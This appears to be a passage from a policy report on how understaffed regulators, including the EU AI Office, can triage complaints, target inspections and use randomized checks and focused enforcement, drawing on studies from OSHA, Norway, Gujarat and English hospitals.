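| | General complaints | Downstream providers | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any person or organisation | Firms whose AI system contains another company's general-purpose AI model | People with a professional connection to the provider, such as employees, contractors and shareholders |
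| Subject | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | The Act's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models | Those models and systems |
| What it must contain | Name and contact details, the country of the incident, a detailed description | Name and contact details, proof of eligibility, the facts, the rules at issue, the reasons for suspecting a violation | A report, with documents if available; no name |
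| What the office does | Takes it into account, follows its own procedure, tells the complainant if the matter is outside its remit | Examines it, tells the firm if the complaint is outside its remit or ineligible | Protects the source's identity, gives updates and can ask questions through a secure inbox |

The general channel excludes complaints about the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's page on the tool. A customer can use the channel to complain about a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. But if a research group tests a model and concludes that its developer never assessed the risks properly, the group has no form to fill in unless it also builds products on the model or has a professional connection to the developer. It could still write a letter or go to the press.

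Downstream providers have a complaint form, which the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) tells them to sign and email. A complaint has to explain why the sender qualifies as a downstream provider and contain enough information for the AI Office to assess it. Article 89 of the *EU AI Act* also requires the model provider's point of contact and the provisions at issue. These requirements shift some of the triage to the complainant. A firm that has to name the rule and set out the facts will think before it complains, although it can now use a chatbot to help with this.

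The larger deterrent is commercial, because a start-up that depends on one supplier's model might rather put up with missing documentation than accuse that supplier under its own name. PPC Land, a news site for the advertising industry, points out that the accused company can see the file when it defends itself, and that the Commission keeps files for ten years after closing them. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, from November 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asks for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information in cases about AI systems.

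*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists members of management bodies among those who may use the tool. The European Commission describes a secure inbox where insiders can answer questions without giving their names, which removes some of the usual difficulty with anonymous tips. Staff should probably read these reports first, because there will be fewer of them than general complaints and only they are likely to reveal a skipped safety test.

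The general channel carries a light legal duty. Article 85 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, requires authorities to take complaints "into account" in their market surveillance and to handle them under their own procedures. Unlike the GDPR, it doesn't require them to investigate each complaint to an appropriate extent or to report progress and the outcome. The office could read a complaint about a chatbot's refund advice, record it, and use it a year later to choose which chatbots to test.

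If the example body had only the lighter duty, it could stop after triage, which would take 3,000 hours for 3,000 complaints, and any further work would be its own decision. If it also had to reach and explain an outcome for each complaint, and this took only four more hours each time, it would need at least 15,000 hours, not counting any long investigations.

The AI Office has less freedom in practice than this suggests. Someone who thinks it ignored a complaint can go to the European Ombudsman, and replying to the ombudsman also takes staff time. National authorities that also enforce the GDPR, such as the CNIL, are in a harder position. A rejected job applicant could describe the same screening tool as a violation of the AI Act or as a misuse of personal data, and the authority has a stronger duty to handle the complaint if it is about personal data. Applicants who ask a chatbot for help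 might well be advised to describe it that way.

### Ways to spend less time on each complaint

Authorities cope with complaints in many ways, and staff interviewed by FRA mentioned grouping, templates, automation and standard replies. The ICO's new framework is the most explicit approach. Under it, a case officer reads each complaint and then records it for information only, writes to the organisation with guidance, or passes it on for investigation. Serious harm, effects on vulnerable people and a large number of people affected count in favour of investigating, while evidence that the organisation has already fixed the problem counts against it. In *UK privacy regulator adopts risk-based triage for data protection complaints*, Boguslawski and Figueiredo (2026) conclude that the ICO is now less likely to investigate complaints.

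The framework also sets a threshold of twelve complaints about one organisation in a month, according to Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework*. When an organisation reaches it, the ICO looks more closely, for example for a shared cause, but it isn't committed to acting. This is a sensible way to notice a pattern of small harms that no single complaint would reveal, but the threshold is the same for firms of every size. A bank with ten million customers might reach it every month without doing anything unusual, while a firm that screens applicants for a few small employers might never reach it, however bad its software is. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by setting the threshold in proportion to a firm's users, if it knows how many users the firm has. Thresholds are also easier to manipulate now that one person with a chatbot can write twelve different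 complaints in an afternoon.

Grouping complaints saves the most time when many people have the same problem. Suppose 200 customers complain about the same false refund advice. If staff investigated 5% of the complaints separately, handling all 200 would take 1,000 hours. If staff instead recognised the pattern, spent half an hour on each complaint and conducted one thorough 150-hour investigation, the total would be 250 hours, and all 200 people would benefit from the result. However, an official may overlook a complaint in the group that describes something worse.

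A regulator can refer a complaint to someone else. The AI Office may pass one to a national authority if the complainant agrees. The UK has gone further by making organisations the first to handle complaints about themselves. Since June 2026, every organisation that handles personal data has had to provide a way to complain, acknowledge each complaint within 30 days, investigate it and report the outcome, according to the ICO's *New data protection complaints law now in force* (2026). A company can often fix a simple mistake faster than a regulator could. But it is a poor judge of its own deliberate violations, and an angry customer whose complaint isn't resolved will write to the regulator anyway.

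The remaining method is a short written refusal that gives the reason and tells the complainant about any other options. A refusal may take only fifteen minutes, but some people will dispute it. If the example body refuses 2,850 complaints, a tenth of those complainants ask for a review, and each review takes three hours, reviews add 855 hours. The ICO considered abolishing reviews for complaints that it only records, but decided that the risk was too high. It also rejected a proposal to refuse every complaint submitted without supporting evidence.

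### A labour agency with a quarter fewer investigators

The Wage and Hour Division offers the best evidence of what happens when a regulator with few staff can turn complaints away. GAO reports that the division's number of investigators fell from 1,035 in 2010 to 780 in 2019, while its budget stayed almost flat. Over the same period, the number of minimum wage and overtime cases the division concluded each year rose from about 22,900 to 24,700.

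| Cases concluded | 2010 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started by a complaint | 18,845 | 15,844 | −16% |
| Started by the agency | 4,072 | 8,860 | +118% |

The agency lost a quarter of its investigators and still more than doubled its proactive work. It could do this because managers may set aside valid complaints. They give a complaint low priority if it involves nothing urgent, such as a dismissal or child labour, and comes from an industry that isn't on a list of low-wage industries with many violations. Staff at all five local offices where GAO interviewed officials said they rarely work on such cases. Staff settle about half of the complaint cases they do take by phoning the worker and the employer, without collecting any records. This works for a missing final payslip but would rarely uncover a wider violation.

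The unpaid wages the agency identified rose by 50% after inflation, so it didn't simply choose easier work that produced less. Some of the increase may reflect better choices of industry and some may reflect larger violations, but GAO doesn't separate the two.

The agency kept poor records of why it turned complaints away. Between 2014 and 2019 it took no action on 20% of the complaints in its database, and the share ranged from 4% in one local office to 46% in another. It also dropped about 8% of the cases that it had accepted, sometimes because no investigator would be free before the legal deadline. The industries that it had promised to put first made up 71% of the dropped cases with a recorded industry, slightly below their 75% to 80% share of all its cases. Officials recorded their reasons only as free text, so nobody could tally them to find out whether the office at 46% received worse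 complaints or had too few staff. GAO recommended that the agency collect the reasons in a form that it could analyse, and the Labor Department agreed.

### People whose complaints nobody investigates

A worker whose complaint is refused may have nowhere else to go. Several states in the American Southeast don't enforce wage law, and GAO notes that in some parts of the country the only alternative is a private lawsuit. Someone owed a few hundred dollars can seldom afford one. The ICO admits in its impact assessment that its own refusals may push people towards the courts at their own expense. noyb, which campaigns for privacy rights, accuses authorities across the EU of inactivity and the Austrian authority of inventing "techniques" for closing cases.

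Refusals can also hide harm from the regulator. The Court of Justice stressed that complaints make authorities aware of violations. Triage rules that prioritise cases with many complainants or good documentation favour people who are organised and confident. Computer Weekly reports that in April 2026 critics accused the ICO of taking too long to decide whether to investigate the Home Office's electronic visa system. Migrants depend on that system, and they may be wary of complaining about the department that decides whether they can stay.

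Defenders of triage reply that an office with a long queue also turns people away, but doesn't tell them. When the average ICO complainant waited around 26 weeks, someone in serious danger could wait behind hundreds of people with trivial grievances, because the office had no consistent way to spot urgent cases. The commissioner, introducing the ICO's consultation summary, accepted that not everyone would welcome the change but argued that the office had to intervene where the risk of harm was greatest.

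The Wage and Hour Division's supporters can add that violations are common and complaints rare in its priority industries, so time taken from low-priority complaints can go to workers who would never have complained. This is a good reply if the regulator does spend the time that way. If it spends the time on guidance or meetings, the refused complainant loses a remedy without anyone else gaining one.

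A regulator can also check whether the complaints it refuses include serious violations. The example body could draw 60 of its 2,850 refused complaints at random each year and spend ten hours on each, which would take 600 hours, or about 1% of its time. If six of the 60 involved a serious violation, staff could estimate that they had turned away roughly 285 such cases, probably between 130 and 570. They would then know that the triage rules needed to change, and could use the six files to help work out how.

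## What inspections achieve and how to choose whom to inspect

Turning away complaints to make time for inspections makes sense only if the inspections do some good, and a regulator can't easily tell from its own records whether they do. Inspectors usually go where someone has complained or been hurt, so the workplaces they visit look worse than the rest even if the visits help. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone inspects, so a useless visit can appear to have worked.

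Random assignment deals with both problems. If a lottery decides which of several hundred similar workplaces get a visit, the visited and unvisited workplaces should otherwise be alike, so a later difference in injuries is probably due to the visits.

### Three studies with random assignment

In 1993 California told its workplace safety agency to choose some of its inspections at random. The rule was meant to improve compliance, but it also created an experiment. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked.

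Harvard Business School's *New study shows that workplace inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* (2012) reports that, in the four years after a visit, inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injury claims and 26% lower compensation costs than uninspected ones. That saved about $355,000 per firm. The researchers found no damage to sales, employment, payroll or company survival. They counted injuries from compensation claims rather than safety logs because firms tend to keep fuller logs after an inspection, which might have made a visit that prevented injuries look as if it caused them.

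OSHA, the federal agency, ran a much larger lottery. From 1999 to 2014 it used a yearly survey of 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries to list those with high injury rates. Most local offices couldn't visit every workplace on their list, so each office entered the number of visits it could manage and software picked that many workplaces at random. An inspector then arrived unannounced, walked through the site looking for hazards, and discussed them with the managers.

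Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each OSHA inspection led to an average of 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) over the next five years, a fall of 9%. They estimated the social benefit at about $125,000 per inspection, roughly 35 times OSHA's cost.

This estimate may be too high. According to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that supported the research, the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance showed only 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection over about four years, a fall of 4%. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least that large about 7% of the time.

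The lower figure, 4%, is conservative because about a quarter of the workplaces not picked in the lottery were inspected within the next three years. A rough correction raises it to about 6%. The longer follow-up and other changes in the later analysis presumably account for the rest of the gap.

Even the lower figure would justify the cost to OSHA, if the effect is real. An inspection cost about $3,400, and Johnson and colleagues value a serious injury at about $53,500, so preventing 0.8 serious injuries is worth about $43,000. This comparison leaves out what employers spent to make their sites safer.

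The closest parallel to a new AI regulator is Norway's environmental agency. Until 2007 it enforced its rules on hazardous substances in manufactured goods only when someone sent a tip. It then decided to check importers systematically. Officials had little idea which importers broke the rules, so they chose them at random.

*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2012) reports that the agency had a list of 1,975 firms that imported goods such as electronics, toys and construction products from Asia, and had completed 534 checks by 2010. In 114 of them, an official visited the firm and filled in a form. In the other 420, called self-audits, the firm filled in the same form and posted it to the agency.

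Officials found violations at 54% of the firms they visited, but only 30% of the self-audits revealed any. Since firms were assigned to inspections or self-audits by lottery, self-audits apparently missed at least 44% of the firms in violation (the 24-point gap divided by 54). Some of those firms may have misunderstood the rules rather than lied.

Visits and self-audits both reduced later violations. The agency found violations at 41% of firms that it hadn't checked the year before. The rate was 28 percentage points lower after a visit and 12 points lower after a self-audit. These specific deterrence effects are large, although the agency didn't record how serious each violation was.

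A letter telling firms to expect more checks had no detectable effect. Telle suggests that firms may have counted on the agency's usual warning for a first violation, and so had little reason to comply before it caught them. The AI Office's preference for dialogue before fines could create the same incentive.

Telle worries that relying on self-reporting could undermine compliance, but when staff hours are the limit, self-audits could still prevent more violations than visits. Suppose a visit takes 40 hours and reading a self-audit takes five. In 200 hours, officials could make five visits or read 40 self-audits. By Telle's estimates, the visits would mean 1.4 fewer firms in violation the next year (5 × 0.28), and the self-audits would mean 4.8 fewer (40 × 0.12).

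The second figure is less reliable than the first, because most of the later checks were also self-audits and some firms may simply have learned how to fill in the form. The agency needed the visits to find out how much the forms missed. For a small regulator, many self-audits with a few random visits to check them would probably work better than either method alone. Norwegian firms pay for their own checks, which protects the agency's budget but doesn't give it more inspectors.

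### From records to a list of visits

OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee in a year, so a lot depends on which ones they choose. Choosing by a prediction, known as targeting, usually takes five steps:

1. Staff collect records on every firm. Johnson and colleagues used each workplace's industry, size, location, age, credit record, past injuries and past inspections, including any that a complaint had prompted.
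2. A formula or statistical model turns the records into a score, such as the number of serious injuries to expect each year.
3. Staff rank the firms by score.
4. Inspectors work down the list until their hours run out. At 100 hours a visit, 5,000 hours cover the first 50 firms.
5. Staff compare what the inspectors found with what the scores predicted, and correct the model.

The second step involves deciding what the score should predict, which is easy to get wrong. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a post on an economics blog, gives an example from the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). When choosing whom to audit, the IRS puts a lot of weight on how easily it can prove wrongdoing, so it audits many people on low incomes who claim a particular tax credit. If it instead audited ten people with incomes above $10 million, nine audits might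 find nothing and the tenth might bring in $500,000. Judged by the money collected, this could be an excellent use of auditors despite the low success rate.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake by ranking firms on the chance of finding any violation. Its inspectors would often find documents missing at small firms but would rarely inspect a large developer with good lawyers and tidy files.

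### The riskiest firms or the ones a visit would help

The score could also predict how much a visit would achieve rather than how dangerous a firm is. For example, a warehouse might be likely to have 20 serious injuries over five years, but a visit would prevent only one because its managers ignore inspectors. A factory might be likely to have 12, of which a visit would prevent four because its managers don't know that a machine lacks a guard. Ranking the two by benefit instead of risk would put the factory ahead of the warehouse.

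The benefit of an inspection is much harder to predict than the risk of injury. Staff can count the injuries at a workplace they didn't inspect, but they can never see the same workplace with and without a visit. Johnson and colleagues dealt with this by using OSHA's lottery. They split the workplaces in half at random and used one half to learn which kinds of workplace had improved most compared with similar ones not selected in the lottery. They then tested the predictions on the other half, and repeated the exercise 250 times with different splits.

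They estimated how many injuries OSHA would have averted if it had made the same number of inspections but chosen the workplaces differently:

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries averted, compared with OSHA's actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Most injuries predicted by a statistical model | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest predicted benefit from a visit | 2.2 times as many |

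The sophisticated rules add surprisingly little to the simple one. A regulator could get most of the gain by applying the simple rule in a spreadsheet, and could explain its choice to any firm that asked. Conversable Economist similarly suggests that machine learning may be most useful for showing how much regulators could gain from better targeting, so that officials can look for a simple rule that comes close. Johnson, Levine and Toffel accept in The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that these gains have to be weighed against concerns about transparency and fairness.

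Choosing workplaces by risk and by benefit gave similar results, probably because a visit prevents more injuries where there are more to prevent. If every visit cut injuries by 9%, it would prevent 5.4 at a workplace with 60 expected injuries and 1.4 at one with 15. The two rules give different results when some firms respond to inspectors far better than others.

OSHA's actual rule did worse partly because it relied on a single year of old data. Its 2008 list, for example, used injuries from 2006. One freak accident that year could put a workplace on the list, even if its managers had fixed the cause long before an inspector arrived. Averaging injuries over four years removes much of this noise.

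Some of the gain probably also comes from choosing larger workplaces. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, while the alternatives select those with the most injuries in total. A site with 2,000 employees can have more injuries than a site with 50 even if its injury rate is much lower. Preventing the most injuries is a reasonable goal, but workers at small, dangerous firms might object that inspectors would hardly ever visit them.

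These figures are estimates from past data, because OSHA never used the alternative rules. They look fairly robust, since models that Johnson and colleagues trained on the lists from 2001 to 2006 still identified good targets on the lists from 2007 to 2010. But firms could change their behaviour if they knew the rule, most easily by reporting fewer injuries.

The estimates also cover only workplaces that OSHA had already listed for their high injury rates. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that such lists include many firms that comply fully despite their injury rates. The lists also miss dangerous firms whose low rates come from inaccurate reports or from hazards that haven't yet caused a serious injury. An AI regulator should worry especially about this second group, because a model that could help someone carry out an attack will have no record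 of harm until someone uses it for one.

### Officials' own choices in Gujarat

A regulator can also let experienced officials decide whom to inspect. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution control board for *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants in three districts to receive extra inspections, so officials couldn't choose where the extra visits went. Each of the 481 plants had at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter.

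The programme more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits that officials chose. When officials used their own judgement, they concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, which could receive ten inspections a year, while half of the plants received less than one.

Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to build a model of how the board chooses plants to inspect. In their simulations, an inspection that officials assign reduces pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. They also found that the board had poor information about pollution, so better measurements would have improved its choices further.

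These results differ from those in California and Norway, where random visits worked well. What happens after a visit probably explains the difference. J-PAL notes that regulators often lack the resources to penalise every violator. If officials can act only against the worst polluters, a random visit to a plant slightly over the limit may change nothing. California's lottery also covered only high-hazard industries, so inspectors had a good chance of finding something worth fixing even on a random visit.

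Officials with discretion may pursue their own goals instead of the policy's, a well-known danger that J-PAL also describes. An inspector could avoid a politically connected plant or visit a rival's more often. The Gujarat results show that the officials' knowledge helped more than any such bias hurt, at least in those three districts, but they don't rule out bias.

### A risk score that failed in English hospitals

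The Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals and other care providers in England. In 2013 it introduced a tool called Intelligent Monitoring, which scored each NHS trust (an organisation that runs one or more public hospitals) on about 150 indicators. These included death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and whistleblower reports. Each indicator counted as 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk, and

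risk score = sum of the trust's points ÷ highest possible sum

For example, a trust with 100 relevant indicators, six showing risk and two showing elevated risk, would have scored 10 points out of a possible 200, or 5%. That would have put it in the third-highest of six risk bands.

Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring*, compared these scores with the results of 103 later inspections by large teams of specialists. Inspectors gave one of the two lowest ratings, "requires improvement" or "inadequate", to 39 of the 50 trusts in the three highest risk bands (78%) and 43 of the 53 in the three lowest (81%). Trusts with lower risk scores therefore did slightly worse, and the tool classified only 47.6% of trusts correctly.

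That last figure makes the tool look even worse than it was. About 80% of all the trusts performed poorly, so labelling every trust as high risk would have been right 80% of the time. Griffiths and colleagues also tested whether the highest risk band alone could identify the very worst trusts. That band contained 27 trusts, including six of the 13 that inspectors rated "inadequate", but missed the other seven. Picking 27 at random would have found three or four, so the tool may have had some value, though chance could explain the difference.

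Griffiths and colleagues can't say why the scores failed, but they offer several possible explanations. The tool weighted every indicator equally, so a weak signal, such as the share of staff vaccinated against flu, could mask a strong one. Most of the data covered a whole trust, which could hide one dangerous ward among twenty good ones. The inspectors' ratings may have been unreliable, or the indicators may have measured different things from the inspectors.

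Before building its later system, Insight, the commission examined which indicators, alone or combined, were most strongly related to inspectors' ratings, according to King's College London's *Improving big data to identify failing hospitals*. This comparison is the fifth step of targeting, and the commission could make it only because it had committed to inspecting every trust whatever its score. If it had visited only the trusts in the top bands, it would have missed the 43 poor performers in the bottom ones.

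### When data, judgement or neither works

One relevant measure can be more useful than many loosely relevant ones. OSHA's records, averaged over four years, predicted injuries well because they counted what OSHA wanted to prevent, in roughly the same way, at thousands of workplaces. The 150 English indicators were less closely related to what inspectors judged, such as whether a hospital was "caring" or "well led".

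Judgement seems to work when officials have seen many of the firms before and the worst offenders stand out. The Gujarat board had both advantages, even though its measurements were poor. There is no particular reason to expect officials to judge well if they are new to a sector or rarely learn what happened at the firms they chose not to inspect.

Even perfect targeting achieves little when violations are very common. If 80% of firms break a rule, a random visit has an 80% chance of finding a violation, and a perfect risk score could raise that only to 100%. If 5% break it, the same score could make each visit 20 times as likely to find a violation. Griffiths and colleagues make a similar point about English hospitals, and suggest that inspecting every trust in turn, or choosing trusts at random, might be better than targeting badly.

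A new regulator rarely knows whether 5% or 80% of firms break a rule. It can start with a round of random visits to find out whether a risk score is worth building.

### Why some inspections should stay random

A regulator that visits only suspected firms can't learn what it misses. Suppose staff score 200 lenders for the risk that their AI systems discriminate, visit the 40 with the highest scores and find violations at 20. The 50% success rate doesn't measure violations among the other 160 lenders, where there might be none or 100.

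If the staff also visit 20 of those 160 at random and find two violations, they can estimate that about 16 of the 160 break the rules. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about four to 48. Even this wide range shows that the score misses some violators, but fewer than 100.

Without random visits, errors in a risk score can also reinforce themselves. Suppose the first version wrongly rates small lenders as safe. Inspectors don't visit them, so none of their violations enter the records, and the next version rates them as safer still. Complaints can start the same cycle. A score based on where people complain would send inspectors to San Francisco's restaurants and keep them away from nannies and cleaners.

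The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns at random, in addition to those it finds suspicious. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to improve the formula that selects other returns. Honest taxpayers may find this unfair, since a random audit can take as much of their time as one prompted by suspicion. But without random audits, the IRS would have to assume that the returns its formula never flags are honest.

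OSHA used random checks to test its data as well as its targeting. It audited a random sample of the workplaces in its injury survey, compared their answers with their own logs, and fined those that had reported inaccurately. Each year its inspection list also included some workplaces that had reported very low injury rates or hadn't answered the survey. An AI regulator that relies on incident reports could test its data in a similar way by visiting a few developers that never report an incident.

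Random visits find less on average than chosen ones. If the ratio from Gujarat held elsewhere, a regulator that made 20 of its 100 visits at random would lose about 13% of the total effect, because each random visit would achieve a third as much as a chosen one (80 + 20/3 = 86.7). That loss seems acceptable for a regulator that doesn't know how good its targeting is. Once it does know, it can make fewer random visits, but it should probably never stop, because firms and products change. Conversable Economist adds that a random element keeps firms with good records from assuming that nobody will check them.

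### What happens when firms know the date

Random timing matters as well as random choice. The US Environmental Protection Agency measures fine particles in the air at more than 1,200 sites, many of which take a reading only every sixth day. The agency publishes the monitoring schedule for the coming year. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used 13 years of satellite data to examine pollution on the other five days.

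The air around these sites contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. This gap is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends, but it rose to more than 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit. It almost disappeared when the air had been good. Zou found no gap around sites that took readings every day, and the gap disappeared when a site on the six-day schedule closed.

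The agency judges whole counties by these readings, and a county that fails can face stricter rules for its factories and lose money for roads. Local officials therefore have a reason to help keep the readings low. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were 10% more likely to issue a warning asking residents to pollute less on days when the monitors were running. The warnings probably account for only part of the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. The gap was largest in places with certain industries, such as wood products, where factories often run below capacity and may find it easier to shift their output.

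A regulator can respond by checking at random times, which complicates its planning, or by checking all the time. Continuous checks can be cheaper than they sound. Daily readings at a site cost about $41,000 a year and readings every sixth day about $21,000, so six times as many readings cost only about twice as much. A regulator can also look for a second source of information that the people under inspection don't control, such as the satellites.

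AI companies keep records, so an inspector can visit on one date and examine what the company did on others. A developer that knows officials will come in the first week of March can prepare for the visit, but preparation helps much less if the officials ask for the safety logs from three weeks chosen at random over the past year. This works only if the law requires the developer to keep the logs and the inspectors can tell whether someone has altered them.

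### Sectors with few firms and no injury statistics

AI regulators have no equivalent of OSHA's injury survey, in which tens of thousands of workplaces reported the same kinds of harm in the same way. This gap matters more in some parts of the AI industry than in others.

Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so a regulator can visit them all instead of using a risk score to choose among them. If there are ten such developers and a visit takes 200 hours, visiting each once takes 2,000 hours, less than 4% of the example body's annual working hours. Officials who return every year would also gain the kind of knowledge that made the Gujarat board's choices valuable, and could decide for themselves which developers need a second visit. That familiarity also makes capture more likely, so rotating the inspectors would help.

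Norway's approach applies best to the thousands of firms that use AI to screen job applicants, set prices or approve loans. Its agency began with a complete list of importers from the customs authority. New York City's officials had no comparable list, so their review of hiring tools covered only employers that had published something. If the law allows it, an AI regulator could ask the companies that sell screening tools for a list of their customers.

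Once staff have a list of firms, they can group them by size and potential harm and choose firms to inspect at random within each group, taking a larger share from the groups that could do the most damage. The Norwegian agency did this, and also returned to many of the same firms a year later. Sixty random visits are enough for a first estimate. If inspectors find violations at six of the 60 firms, the true rate is probably between 5% and 20%, precise enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one.

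Measuring whether the visits reduce harm is much harder. The OSHA study covered more than 13,000 workplaces, and its planned analysis still left the effect on injuries uncertain. No AI regulator will inspect that many firms soon, and a regulator overseeing ten developers couldn't detect a 9% fall in any outcome. But Telle found a clear effect with 534 checks by counting violations instead of injuries. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 41% to 26%, a regulator would need about 150 firms that it had checked the year before and 150 that it hadn't. A small body could manage this over two or three years, particularly if many of the checks were self-audits.

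Fewer violations don't always mean less harm, since a firm can complete every required document and still sell a biased tool. Inspectors should therefore record how serious each violation is. They should also expect reported incidents to rise after a visit, as injuries recorded in safety logs did, because inspected firms may keep better records.

The benefit of $125,000 per inspection can't be applied to AI inspections, because it depends on what a workplace injury costs and how many injuries an inspection prevents. Nobody has comparable figures for a biased screening tool or a skipped safety test.

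An AI regulator will probably still want to build a risk score from easily found information, such as a firm's number of users, its published policies and the complaints against it. The English experience suggests testing the score before using it. Staff could record a prediction for each firm in the first random sample, hide the predictions from the inspectors, and then compare them with the results. If firms with high scores turn out no worse than firms with low ones, the regulator has lost a few days of work and can continue to choose at random until it has better data.

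## How enforcement against one firm changes the conduct of others

A regulator with few staff will not visit most firms, however well it chooses which to inspect. Suppose officials visit 10 of 200 firms, and each visit makes that firm 28 percentage points less likely to break the rules the next year, as Telle estimated in Norway. The visits then prevent about three violations (10 × 0.28). If news of the visits also makes each of the other 190 firms 3 percentage points less likely to break the rules, it prevents about six more (190 × 0.03). General deterrence can therefore prevent more violations than the visits themselves, even if it barely changes any one firm's behaviour.

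Enforcement against one firm changes the conduct of others only if their managers hear about it, believe their own firm could be next, know what compliance requires and can afford it. The Norwegian letter announcing more checks reached firms directly but had no detectable effect, perhaps because they expected only a warning for a first violation. If a regulator fines a developer for lacking "appropriate" safeguards but doesn't explain what was wrong with them, other developers will know that they should worry but not what to change.

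Firms seem to tell each other about enforcement. In *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance*, Almunia, Henning and colleagues (2025) studied Uganda's value added tax, where the tax authority can compare what a seller and a buyer report about their transactions. The researchers randomly chose which pairs of trading partners would be subject to enforcement letters. Those pairs corrected 23.8% of the discrepancies in their reports, fourteen times the rate among other pairs. Sellers made most of the corrections, even when only the buyer had received a letter, so some buyers had presumably told them about it. Rival AI developers have less reason to talk to each other than a buyer and a seller do, but they share lawyers and read the same news.

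Hearing about more cases may also lead to better conduct. A draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) cites a survey of 233 manufacturing firms. Those that could recall more examples of enforcement against others were more likely to say they had improved their environmental performance. This is weak evidence, because firms that already care about the rules probably also pay more attention to enforcement.

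### Concentrating checks on some of the firms

A regulator with few staff can spread its checks so thinly that they deter nobody. *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2002) gives the example of taxpayers who can each gain $100 by falsely claiming a deduction. The penalty is $1,000, and the tax authority has enough staff to audit 6% of taxpayers. If everyone faces the same 6% chance of an audit, the expected penalty is only $60, less than the $100 gain, so everyone cheats.

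The authority could instead announce that it will audit 12% of people whose names begin with A to M and nobody else. The expected penalty for people in that group rises to $120, so they stop cheating, while everyone else cheats as before. The authority has deterred half the population instead of none, with the same number of audits.

The authority could do slightly better still. A 10% audit rate is just enough to deter someone with $100 to gain, and the authority has enough staff to apply that rate to 60% of the population.

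Lando and Shavell give a general condition for when this works. Let P be the detection probability if the regulator treats everyone alike, and p* the probability at which each hour of enforcement does the most good. If

P ≤ p*

the regulator should apply the probability p* to a share P/p* of the population and leave the rest alone. In the tax example, P is 6% and p* is 10%, so the share is 60%. If P is higher than p*, everyone should face some chance of detection, though one group may still face a higher chance than another.

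The same reasoning applies to the 50 sellers of AI screening tools, who each save €5 million by breaking a rule and comply only if their chance of a fine is at least one in three. If the regulator inspects ten at random each year, each seller faces a 20% chance of a fine, which deters none of them. If it announces that it will choose the ten from a particular group of 30, each seller in that group faces a one-in-three chance and complies.

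The advantage of focusing enforcement on one group depends on firms having similar amounts to gain from breaking the rules. If the gains range evenly from almost nothing to a very large sum, doubling the detection probability for half of the firms deters about as many more firms in that half as it stops deterring in the other. Lando and Shavell also find no advantage if the regulator can hire more staff at a constant cost, since a level of enforcement worth paying for in one group is then worth paying for in every group. The AI Office can't hire that easily, so focusing could still help it.

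Closer watch deters firms only if they know about it. If the regulator keeps its choice of 30 sellers secret, all 50 assume they face the average 20% chance of inspection and break the rule. The other 20 would learn from an announcement that they are safe, but they would have broken the rule anyway. A regulator with enough staff for 17 inspections a year could deter all 50 by treating them alike, so it would lose some of that compliance by announcing that it was watching only 30.

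Firms may also try to leave the watched group. Lando and Shavell point out that drivers can avoid a heavily patrolled highway by taking another road, whereas taxpayers are unlikely to change their names to avoid an audit. An AI company might put a risky product into a small subsidiary. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, describes evidence that American corporations have done this with environmentally risky activities to protect the parent company's assets. A regulator should therefore define the group by something that is hard to change, such as how many people use a product, and count subsidiaries together.

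Lando and Shavell leave fairness aside, but it is probably the most serious objection. A watched seller pays €5 million to comply and may lose customers to an identical competitor that nobody checks. Job applicants who face the competitor's tool get no protection. The regulator could change the group every year to share the burden, but sellers would then have a reason to comply only in the years they were watched.

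A regulator can more easily defend focusing on a group of firms if it chose them for the harm they could do. Touzet, for example, advises the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Lando and Shavell's argument holds even when the watched firms are no more dangerous than the others, so it is stronger when they are more dangerous.

### Moving violators into a closely watched group

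A regulator can also adjust how closely it watches each firm based on that firm's behaviour. The economist Winston Harrington proposed a model of this in 1988 to explain why American firms complied with environmental rules most of the time, even though fines were so rare and small that breaking the rules should have been profitable. According to Heyes, regulators in Connecticut knew of 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221.

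In Harrington's model, when officials find a violation at a firm in the ordinary group, they move the firm to a closely watched group. It can return only after an inspection finds that it complies. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model in a laboratory. The table uses figures from that experiment, converted into thousands of euros.

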